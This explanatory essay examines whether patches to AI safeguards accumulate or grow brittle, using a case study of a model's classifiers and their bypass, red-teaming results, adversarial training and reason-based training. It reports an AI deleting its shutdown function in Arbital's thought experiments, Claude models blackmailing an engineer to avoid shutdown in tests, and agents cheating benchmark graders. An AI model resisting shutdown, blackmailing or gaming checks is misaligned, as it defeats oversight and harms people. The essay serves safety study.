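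The same jailbreak can change level over time, because capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored high. Today it would score zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

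The scale gives developers a reason to leave some jailbreaks unpatched, which could reduce both the number of patches that accumulate and the harmless requests they block. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, the June bypass provided no capability gain and would have been rated CJS-0. Anthropic patched it anyway, while the government's order was still in force. An agreed scale might have let Anthropic and the government settle on a lighter response, but only if they had also agreed on the capability gain, which they disputed.

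One drawback of scoring jailbreaks against the available alternatives is that a jailbreak's score falls as other developers release stronger models, even if the harm it enables stays the same. One developer with weak safeguards could therefore lower the scores of jailbreaks of other developers' models.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS, which security teams have used for about two decades to score software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's version is far less settled, and the company still labels the published text an early draft, though it used the same four criteria when it reported on its next model in September.

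### Relaxing the safeguards

After tightening the cybersecurity classifier in June, Anthropic began to reduce false positives, starting with biology. It had released Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked because it did not yet have a more precise classifier and judged that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

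Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it after experts inside and outside the company had commented on the changes. The new classifier, announced on 7 August, was meant to let through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a less capable model, so professional researchers could not yet use Fable 5 for much of their work.

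Anthropic reported an 85% fall in diverted biology requests but published no miss rate. It said only that it had verified the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient one. A developer can reduce any classifier's false positives by raising the threshold for blocking, but the classifier will then miss more harmful requests. In Piet and colleagues' experiment, changing only the threshold of the classifier they never retrained cut false positives from 1% to 0.1% of harmless requests and raised missed jailbreaks from 2.0% to 4.2%.

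On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which had 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Part of the improvement came from a change in what Anthropic wanted to block. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often don't have the source code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Less than three months earlier, the government had restricted Fable 5 because of the June bypass, which had mostly got the model to identify flaws in source code, as Fable 5.1 now does on request.

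The new classifier also blocked far less work that was purely defensive, such as writing secure code, fixing known flaws and responding to incidents. Anthropic had never intended to block this work, so policy does not explain the drop. The new classifier still blocked more defensive work than the classifiers on Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at cybersecurity and for which Anthropic accepted a smaller safety margin.

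This time Anthropic also published evidence about attacks. In one test, an AI model tried to get Fable 5.1 to help with concrete tasks, such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom. The attacker could call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times, learned each time whether the classifiers had blocked it, and could go back and try another approach. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5 against this adaptive attacker.

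Outside testers under contract to Anthropic reported similar results. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. Its testers found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got a working exploit by combining Fable 5.1's answers to permitted requests with a less capable model's work. A patch to Fable 5.1 could prevent this only by blocking requests that are harmless on their own. Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

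Together these tests are the best evidence in the Fable 5 case that a developer can recover lost usefulness without making attacks noticeably easier. Because Anthropic changed several things between the two versions, the tests do not show whether the result came from better training data, the new policy or something else.

The safeguards still measurably reduced performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so any difference between them comes from the safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity classifiers interrupting unrelated tasks.

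One safety result got worse in the underlying model, not in the classifiers. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 94.7% of harmful single-message requests, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. It also scored almost two percentage points below Claude Opus 5, mostly because, when asked about illegal drugs, it would refuse but then add practical details meant to reduce harm. With Anthropic's system prompt for the Claude website, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 99.5%, so the prompt made up for nearly all of the loss. Developers who build products on the model do not get that prompt automatically, and Anthropic advises them to add similar safeguards.

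Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, again with cybersecurity and biology safeguards. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic had recently expanded the programmes through which organisations doing legitimate security or biology work can apply to use Mythos. Expanding access can reduce false positives for specialists without changing the classifier. A request to test a network for weaknesses may read the same whether it comes from the network's owner or an intruder, so a classifier that receives only the text cannot reliably tell the two apart.

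### Unreported failures and unannounced patches

People outside Anthropic know about the June bypass because Amazon's researchers reported it and the government acted on the report. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak for a crime has good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic has invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports, but the invitation mainly reaches people who want the flaws fixed. JailbreakChat contained only the jailbreaks its users chose to share. Piet and colleagues left out jailbreaks written for a single harmful purpose, so their error rates don't cover those.

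Developers can search their own traffic for unreported misuse, but what they find depends on their search method. In June, Anthropic began asking Claude to assess the safety of each conversation immediately after answering. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reported in October, in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, that this method uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Before this discovery, a count of known failures would have omitted that misuse.

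The new method also misses some harmful conversations. With Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a more powerful classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the most serious ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Zhang and colleagues measured the method against that classifier, so neither detection rate accounts for harmful conversations that the classifier itself missed.

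Outsiders also rarely know how many patches a commercial model has received. Anthropic announced the new cybersecurity classifier on 30 June and the rewritten biology rules in August, but it also said it would keep updating its classifiers as it learned about new jailbreak techniques. A user whose request goes through one day and is blocked the next can't easily tell whether the developer has changed a classifier, edited the system prompt or replaced the model. Without a count of patches, outsiders can't work out how large each patch's downsides have been or how many failures it has prevented.

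## The view that patches pile up into brittle safety

There is little public data on patches, so people who expect patching to fail argue mostly from the causes of failures. They say that if a patch leaves the cause in place, another failure will follow and the developer will have one more patch to maintain. The oldest version of the argument predates ChatGPT and concerns an AI that pursues a goal.

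### The nearest route left open

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote about the problem on Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped to found. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness:

1. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage.
2. As it becomes more capable, it can consider more options, and it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that.
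3. The AI switches to cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug they can list, so it starts planning research into a new one.
4. The programmers penalise giving people drugs by force. The AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade them to take heroin voluntarily, and the programmers penalise that too.
5. The AI goes back to taking out the garbage. Later it becomes capable enough to stop anyone from editing its goal, and it finds the option of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

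The pattern repeats because the AI keeps ranking its options by the same goal. Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 98 and jokes 5. A penalty of 100 reduces heroin's score to zero, which puts cocaine at the top. Whatever made heroin score highly does the same for its close substitutes, so the new best option tends to be very similar to the old one.

Arbital expects patches to pile up into brittle safety only when something is searching for ways to reach a goal, there are too many similar options for people to list, and people can't specify exactly what they want. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a programmer to check every square. Chess is too large for that, but a programmer can define checkmate exactly, so a chess program doesn't need endless patches to its definition of winning.

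Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied on the same page that people were unlikely to build an AI that maximises a goal minus a list of penalties, because the design was so obviously hopeless. Yudkowsky suspected that other designs would end up maximising something too. Today's chatbots don't work from a formula for happiness, but a jailbreak can still meet all three conditions because the user does the searching. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can try one wording after another, there are too many wordings to list, and no developer has an exact definition of a harmful request. If the argument is right, we should expect another route to be open near the one just closed, but we can't tell from it how long an attacker will take to find that route.

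Arbital's *Patch resistance* uses that term for problems that simple fixes move somewhere else. Some of these problems arise because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on:

1. Programmers write a shutdown function. The AI can edit its own code, and it deletes the function because it can achieve more while running.
2. The programmers penalise deleting or blocking the function. The AI writes another function that restarts it after each shutdown.
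3. The programmers penalise running after a shutdown. The AI builds a separate program to carry on its work while it is off.

Other problems are hard to patch because human values are complicated. A short description of what people want leaves many things out, and correcting one omission doesn't correct the rest.

Yudkowsky saw a precedent in rule-based AI. Researchers who used logical rules to reason about whether a burglary or an earthquake had set off an alarm needed more and more special cases. A causal model, which records that either event can set off the alarm, gives sensible answers without them. On his account, the special cases multiplied because the rules could not represent the structure of the problem, so more careful patching would not have helped. He also warned that safety measures patched until they work at one level of AI ability will probably break at a much higher level.

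### Two causes of jailbreaks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, offered a diagnosis specific to language models. They traced jailbreaks to two causes:

- **Competing objectives:** developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe. An attacker can word a request so that refusing it would conflict with the other two aims.
- **Mismatched generalisation:** a model's abilities extend to more kinds of request than its safety training does, so it can understand some requests that it never learned to refuse.

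The team tested 30 jailbreak methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful prompts drawn from the two companies' own safety testing. Anthropic appeared to have trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. One popular role-play jailbreak got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 75% of the prompts but failed on Claude every time. Yet for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of the other methods worked on Claude. The apparent patch missed these other attacks and also blocked too much, since Claude refused even a harmless request placed inside the role-play jailbreaks.

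More training against role play would have removed neither cause. OpenAI based GPT-4's training on a method that penalised a model for moving far from its original text predictions, even during safety training, so an attacker could still find another way to make the aim of matching those predictions conflict with safety. New role-play examples would also leave every other unusual form of request uncovered. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not help by itself. GPT-4 understood and sometimes answered disguised requests that GPT-3.5 could not understand, so its extra ability had created a new weakness.

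The strongest attacks combined several weaker ones. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three, so a developer who patches each technique separately leaves many combinations untested. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also argues that a model that resists individual techniques can fail when an attacker combines them.

Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Quanta Magazine describes filters on incoming prompts as much cheaper and easier to deploy than retraining or fine-tuning, but a filter that runs on a weaker model falls short of that standard and may not understand a disguised request that the main model can answer. The experiment used models from early 2023, so it is better evidence for the diagnosis than for any estimate of how vulnerable current systems are.

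### Lessons from software security

Williams-King and colleagues based their criticism of "bandaids" on the history of computer security. In languages such as C, a program can write outside the memory set aside for its data, and an attacker can use this to take control of the program. These errors make up about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities. Researchers spent decades devising defences, but attackers found ways round them. The lasting solutions were to write programs in languages that prevent these errors or to prove mathematically that the code has none.

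Williams-King and colleagues see the same weakness in language models, because user input can act as a command. One simple phrase could override the system prompt on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. Willison (2026) quotes researchers who expect defence against prompt injection to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models can genuinely tell whose text they are reading. The precedent from image recognition is discouraging, since some 9,000 papers on pictures altered to fool classifiers produced no satisfactory long-term defence.

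Williams-King and colleagues ask developers to keep instructions separate from data and to verify a model's behaviour independently. For systems whose failure could be catastrophic, they want mathematical guarantees. In one proposal, an AI would supply a proof that an action is safe, and a simple program would check the proof. In another, the AI would estimate the probability of harm and act cautiously when uncertain. Such rigour is expensive. NASA spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program, or $75 a line, to get at least 1,500 times fewer bugs per line than ordinary professional software. Williams-King and colleagues also acknowledge that human intentions are hard to express in a form that a proof can use. Their alternative to patching therefore faces the difficulty Arbital described of specifying exactly what people want.

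*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) pitted AI agents against each other and found that software patches can do badly against an attacker who keeps trying. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. Separately, once a repair had stopped the original exploit, at least one other tested exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. The 117 rounds came from continuing contests, so they are not independent trials. In at least one round, the attacker read the patch before getting round it, whereas users of a commercial chatbot cannot read its patches.

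There is also a mathematical argument that patching can never be complete. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) extended Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to show that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. In an announcement by his employer, the US standards agency NIST, he said that after adding statements to fix each contradiction, "you're back to where you started". His proof shows that some successful prompt always exists, but not how to find it. Jailbreaks could still become extremely rare, and Vassilev recommends continuous patching.

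### Corrections on top of corrections

Patches can also make a system harder to change, even if each one works. Sculley, Holt and colleagues described this problem in their 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drawing on experience at Google. Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in building software create later. One such shortcut is a correction cascade, in which engineers train a small model to adjust the output of an existing one, then another to adjust the result, and so on.

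Suppose one model estimates house prices 10% too high, and a second learns to correct its estimates. If an engineer then fixes the first model, the second still lowers every estimate, so the final prices are too low. Sculley and colleagues called this an "improvement deadlock", because improving any one part makes the whole system worse. They proposed teaching the original model to handle the different cases itself, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

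Safety layers can depend on one another in a similar way. Anthropic's system prompt made up for most of a drop in Fable 5.1's own safe responses, so anyone who later edits that prompt has to check what it was compensating for. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) describes "prompt cascades" in business software built on language models, where teams add instructions such as "be polite" or "do not promise refunds" until the system prompt becomes hard to edit safely. The paper recommends moving some of these constraints into ordinary code that can check them reliably. It presents a conceptual framework without measurements, so it doesn't establish how quickly prompts become harder to edit.

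### How closely models resemble expert systems

The growth of the rule base is the weakest part of the comparison. XCON kept gaining rules, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of a network's weights without adding more weights, so patches to the weights pile up only figuratively. Patches do literally pile up in system prompts, and can in the written policies behind some classifiers, because each one can add a line that later editors have to take into account.

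The comparison with XCON fits better for interactions between patches, though these happen differently in a learned system. When one XCON rule disrupted another, a maintainer could in principle trace the connection. Sculley and colleagues wrote that in machine learning "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a learned system mixes its inputs together and no part is truly independent. Nobody can read a network's weights and list what a patch changed, so interference is harder to trace than in XCON. It is not necessarily more common, because a developer can retrain a model on old cases along with the new one, and training may find weights that work for both.

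Models can also miss the reason for a correction. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children did not mention that the drug can stain their teeth. A fine-tuning example that pairs a request with a refusal may also leave out the reason, and the model can then learn the wrong lesson. Claude v1.3 refused harmless role play, as it would if training had taught it to avoid role play rather than harm.

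System prompts can have the same defect. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss Grok, which sometimes answered as if it were Elon Musk. xAI eventually told it not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this instruction as an awkward patch that leaves the underlying problem in place. A later editor who had only the instruction would have to guess which behaviour it was meant to prevent.

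Expert systems relied on specialists to write and maintain their rules, and AI developers also need people who can find failures and decide what a model should refuse. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* reports the AI researcher's argument that models had improved in some weak areas only because human annotators made brittle, labour-intensive fixes. That argument was about ability rather than safety, and later progress has made it out of date. Safety work is also becoming less dependent on experts, since AI systems can now find failures and write patches themselves.

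### What would count against this view

The main objection is that models learn general lessons from examples of bad behaviour. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, so the robot breaks a blue one next time. A robot that could learn from these prohibitions might work out that it should not break any vases. Armstrong left open whether a system could generalise from rules about vases and cats to a rule against imprisoning children.

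One commenter on the post argued that neural networks tend to learn simple general rules before exceptions, which would favour a rule like "don't break vases". Another replied that the simplest rule is not always the intended one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is simpler than whatever they meant to reward. Critics of patching can therefore accept that good behaviour generalises to many ordinary situations and still doubt that it extends to requests designed to elicit bad behaviour.

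Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated patches have a cumulative benefit in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They studied the programs that score AI agents in benchmarks, which agents can sometimes trick into passing them without doing the task. One AI agent looked for a way to cheat, a second patched the scoring program, and a check confirmed that an honest solution still passed. The cycle ran up to ten times for each task. Each patch pushed the cheating agent towards another exploit, much as Arbital would predict.

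The patches nevertheless gave some protection against exploits from outside the experiment. On KernelBench, where every task uses the same scoring program, the success rate of publicly reported exploits fell from 62% to zero. On Terminal Bench, which has more varied tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%. When a stronger model had to find its own exploits, the rate fell from 76% to zero on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal Bench. These results fit Arbital's condition that the space of options must be too large to cover. Conversations with a chatbot vary far more than either benchmark, which favours the critics. However, the patches in this experiment were code edits, which could not generalise as a trained model might.

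A new jailbreak is only weak evidence that patching is failing, since people on every side expect some. Stronger evidence against the critics would be a system that kept doing well on all three measures (unseen failures, usefulness and cost) through both a long series of patches and a large increase in the model's ability, which is when Yudkowsky expects old patches to break.

Fable 5 is a partial test of Williams-King and colleagues' prediction that attackers will keep winning. Its safeguards relied on classifiers that Anthropic patches by retraining, yet testers found no universal jailbreak before its release. This is evidence against the strongest version of the prediction. The Amazon researchers' bypass worked on a narrower range of tasks, which is consistent with a weaker version.

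## The view that patches add up because trained models generalise

People who think patches add up say the comparison with expert systems is wrong from the start. A trained model uses the same weights for every input, so one correction, unlike a new rule in an expert system, can cover cases that nobody wrote down.

A simple filter might score requests on two features, adding one weight if a request seeks help to hurt someone and another if it is written as a story. It blocks any request that scores 1 or more. Both weights start at zero, so a harmful request written as a story gets through. The developer trains the filter on that request, which adds 1 to the weight of each feature present. The filter now also blocks harmless stories, so the developer trains it on one labelled acceptable, and the story weight drops back to zero.

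| Request | Score at first | After training on the harmful story | After also training on a harmless story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, as a story | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful, asked plainly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless story | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The filter blocks plain harmful requests even though it was never trained on any. A rule written for the original failure ("if a request is harmful and is a story, block it") would have let them through.

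In a filter like this, training on one input changes the score of another in proportion to the number of features they share. A language model learns its own features during pre-training, and they are far more numerous and less cleanly separated. The argument therefore depends on whether the model has a feature close to "seeks help to hurt someone" and whether the correction changes it. Claude v1.3's refusal of harmless role play suggests that a correction can make a model react to the form of a request rather than the intent behind it.

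Old patches also do not have to stay in the system. A developer can save the failures as a dataset, discard the patched model and train its successor on the whole dataset at once. XCON's developers could not safely rewrite an old rule unless they knew what it was for, but a saved failure can be useful even if nobody remembers why the earlier model failed.

### Early experiments with repeated patching

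Most of the experiments that first supported this view used models far weaker than today's. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) repeatedly patched a classifier that detected offensive messages. They first trained it on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write offensive messages that it would pass as safe. After collecting 1,000 of these messages, they retrained the classifier on them and the original comments, and asked workers to try to fool the new version.

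Workers could earn up to five points by fooling the classifier. They averaged 4.56 against the original, 2.56 after one patch and 1.6 after two. This is a reasonable test of whether the patches generalise, because the workers wrote new messages and learned after each attempt whether it had worked. After the third patch, the classifier caught slightly more of the offensive Wikipedia comments in a test set, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85% to 71%.

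In a fourth round, Dinan and colleagues let workers reply to part of a conversation, and the workers' average score rose to 2.89. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless alone but cruel as an answer to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. The classifier received only the last message, so it could not have learned the difference from any number of single-message examples. The team had to give it the rest of the conversation as well as new examples.

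Three or four rounds can't show whether the gains continue. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20, on a task unrelated to safety: deciding whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. They used only ten paragraphs, so that the model could improve quickly. Crowdworkers wrote 11,000 examples under each of three conditions:

- with no model to fool;
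- trying to fool a model that never changed;
- trying to fool a model that the team retrained after every round.

The team then tested the models on about 1,000 examples that researchers had written without trying to fool any model. Training on ordinary examples gave the best results for the first four rounds, but the gains levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on failures of the regularly updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. The adversarially trained model was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people. The adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value over the long run.

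They also reused the saved examples to train a newer model of a different design. It reached 85.8% accuracy with the examples from the updated model and 83.1% with the ordinary ones. The advantage was smaller, about 16% fewer errors, but it is direct evidence that failures found in one model can help train its successor. The improvement did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two outside test sets, all the round-20 models did about as well as the model the team had started with.

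Meta applied the method to a commercial-scale chatbot in *Llama 2* (2023). More than 350 people red-teamed the model, attacking it to find its faults, in several rounds over some months. Meta used what they found to train the next version. In Meta's example, a tester attacking the seven-billion-parameter model at first found 1.8 prompts an hour that produced a forbidden answer. After several rounds, the rate fell to 0.45 an hour.

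Each new version also resisted, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in the previous round. Because Meta had trained on data from those rounds, this figure is weaker evidence that the training generalises than the hourly rate is. But the hourly rate may also have been affected by testers becoming more skilled or running out of ideas. Meta also increased the safety data in stages, up to about 100,000 examples, while keeping about 900,000 examples of helpful answers. Safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores stayed level, but the model refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

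In *HarmBench* (2024), an outside test, human-written jailbreaks worked on the three sizes of Llama 2's chat model at most 1.5% of the time, compared with 25–39% for six other open models. GCG, the computer-search attack that Piet and colleagues also used, succeeded 29–35% of the time against Llama 2 and 58–73% against the others. The models differed in more than their safety training, so not all of the gap is due to Meta's patches. But the results are consistent with Llama 2's safety training carrying over well to human-written attacks and only partly to machine-made ones.

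### Attackers and defenders that train together

Human testers are expensive, and each round of testing covers only the attacks they think of. Researchers have since automated the exchange. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which an attacker learns to get harmful answers while a defender learns to withhold them. Because both keep improving, neither can rely on tricks that work only against an earlier version of the other.

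The researchers started with four open models that their developers had already trained for safety. Across 11 safety benchmarks, Self-RedTeam lowered the attack success rate by an average of 36% relative to the original models. With that reduction, an attack that had worked 20% of the time would work about 13% of the time. The method also improved safety about 17% more than training the defender against a fixed attacker. An attacker trained alone against an unchanging defender produced less varied attacks, which probably explains part of the advantage. Wallace and colleagues had found the same kind of benefit when human attackers faced a model that kept changing.

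That result supports the claim that corrections can accumulate in a model's weights, but on average nearly two thirds of the original attack successes remained. An automated attacker can explore only the kinds of input its designers allow, and training may not carry over to other kinds.

Language is one such boundary. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) reports controlled experiments with a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training in English alone was not enough to make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm, apparently because the models had learned a response to harm that was partly tied to English. Training in several languages improved safety without lowering scores on a broad test of knowledge.

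### Training on reasons as well as answers

A bare refusal, like MYCIN's tetracycline rule, omits the reason behind it. Anthropic researchers have proposed an extra training stage to shape what a model later learns from demonstrations of good behaviour. They hypothesise that demonstrations don't specify the intended lesson precisely enough, especially when it involves complex principles.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, found signs that refusal training often fails to bring out all of a model's knowledge about safety. When they sampled several answers to an unfamiliar jailbreak and chose the best, safety improved significantly as the number of answers grew. So the model could answer safely but didn't do so reliably. They concluded that training directly on refusals leads a model to rely on superficial shortcuts. If they are right, a better patch would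 teach the model to use knowledge it already has.

#### Teaching the policy itself

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to do this for its o-series models, which reason in text before they answer. The company had concluded that making a model work out the rules from labelled examples was inefficient and left it unsure where the limits were. The new method has four steps:

1. Train a model to be helpful, with no safety data.
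2. Give it requests together with the relevant safety policy, and have it reason about the policy before answering.
3. Remove the policy from those conversations and train the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. Improve its reasoning with further training, in which a second model that has the policy scores the answers.

People write the policies, but the training examples need no human labels. Wei and colleagues had warned that a more capable model could understand disguised requests its safety training didn't cover. But a model that reasons about a policy can use the same ability to recognise the hidden request and refuse it.

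OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted a standard set of jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was also less likely to refuse harmless requests. It said o1's safety training generalised strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but its announcement gave no figures for those. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, welcomed the results but pointed out that the test jailbreaks were essentially designed for models without this training, so attacks aimed at o1's reasoning might do better. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces some remaining unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to their base models, which suggests that the training does not fully replace what a model learned earlier.

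#### Judging the answer instead of the request

Deliberative alignment still taught a model mainly to decide whether to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how this failed in OpenAI's o3. The model fully answered a neutral-sounding technical question about setting off pyrotechnics, but refused a slightly more suspicious question that asked for the same information.

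OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to judge its own answer. During training, one model scores each answer for safety, *s*, and another for helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is *r* = *h* × *s*. A detailed but dangerous answer might score *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. General advice that leaves out the dangerous details might get a reward of 0.6. Hiding a bad purpose helps an attacker less under this scheme, because the same details are dangerous whatever reason the user gives.

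To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the type of safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related requests taken from ChatGPT conversations. The new training made answers safer on dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses, and made little difference to safety on the rest. Human reviewers also compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe and 87% of the old one's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%.

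GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differed in many other ways. Graders rated the harm moderate or high in 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to requests related to biological weapons, compared with 43% of o3's. This matters for patching because a failure that reveals less does less damage before the developer fixes it. The requests came from real traffic and covered subjects for which OpenAI had written policies, so the study provides better evidence about handling ambiguous requests than about resisting new kinds of attack.

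#### Explaining why

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which is separate from the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company moved away from training on a simple list in January 2026 and published a version meant to teach Claude how to think as well as what to do. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) describe the constitution as a 20,000-word account of Claude's values and character that Anthropic uses in several kinds of training.

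*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of training on answers with training on reasons. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes did seriously unethical things in tests with fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team thinks this happened largely because nearly all of the relevant safety training was ordinary chats. Good behaviour in chats had not carried over to situations where the model could act on its own.

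The team tried several patches on Claude Sonnet 4, which behaved badly in 22% of trials across three such tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime):

| Training data | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 situations like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which it also explains its values | about 3% |
| The same with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
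| A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The last result is the most striking because the advice conversations contained only one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of near-copies, and the AI in them had no dilemma of its own and did nothing except talk. The model trained on them also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the subject. Claude had rewritten each answer in the conversations to fit the constitution better, and when the team left out that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

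In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Patches can add up only if their benefits last through later training in this way.

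A patch made from a test can also leave developers unable to detect a wider problem with that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies of the blackmail test and almost stopped blackmailing people in it. Yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the near-copies.

These tests tempted the model to misbehave, but nobody was trying to jailbreak it. Resisting temptation may generalise more easily than resisting an attacker who keeps changing approach. Kutasov and colleagues themselves think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak. They experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and they say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

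### The critics' reply

Critics of patching can accept most of these results and still argue that bare examples generalised poorly, as they had said, because otherwise developers would not have had to start teaching reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic, and Wang and colleagues all say something similar about their field's standard method.

In the experiments by Dinan's team, Wallace's team and Meta, bare examples did help with new attempts in the same setting. They helped much less, or not at all, when the setting changed from single messages to conversations, from ten paragraphs to outside tests, from English to other languages, or from chatting to taking actions. This limit matters more for safety than for most uses of machine learning because an attacker is free to change the setting.

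Written principles also change case by case. OpenAI's old policy on wrongdoing depended on whether a request sought "advice or instructions". For safe completions, the company changed the test to whether an answer would make harm materially easier, listed several forms of such help, and kept a separate rule for users who openly state a harmful intent. Meta repeatedly revised its guidelines for Llama 2 as testers found new risks, and Anthropic added detailed exemptions to the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier. Each revision can also make saved examples out of date. A refusal that was correct under OpenAI's old policy may be a mistake under the new one, so a developer who reuses old failures has to check that the answers saved with them are still correct.

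Defenders can reply that revising a principle is much less work than revising a rule base. Under deliberative alignment, a developer can change the paragraph that states a principle and have a model generate new training examples from it. The model trained on those examples then applies the paragraph to requests the developer never considered.

That wide reach also makes errors more damaging. Thezvi argues that training a model to follow written rules helps only if the rules capture what people want and the model already tends to apply them in that spirit. A bad XCON rule might misplace one type of disk drive, but a badly worded principle can affect every answer in which the model applies it. The same model may also have helped write and grade the examples used to train it on that principle.

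## The view that patching never ends but can be kept under control

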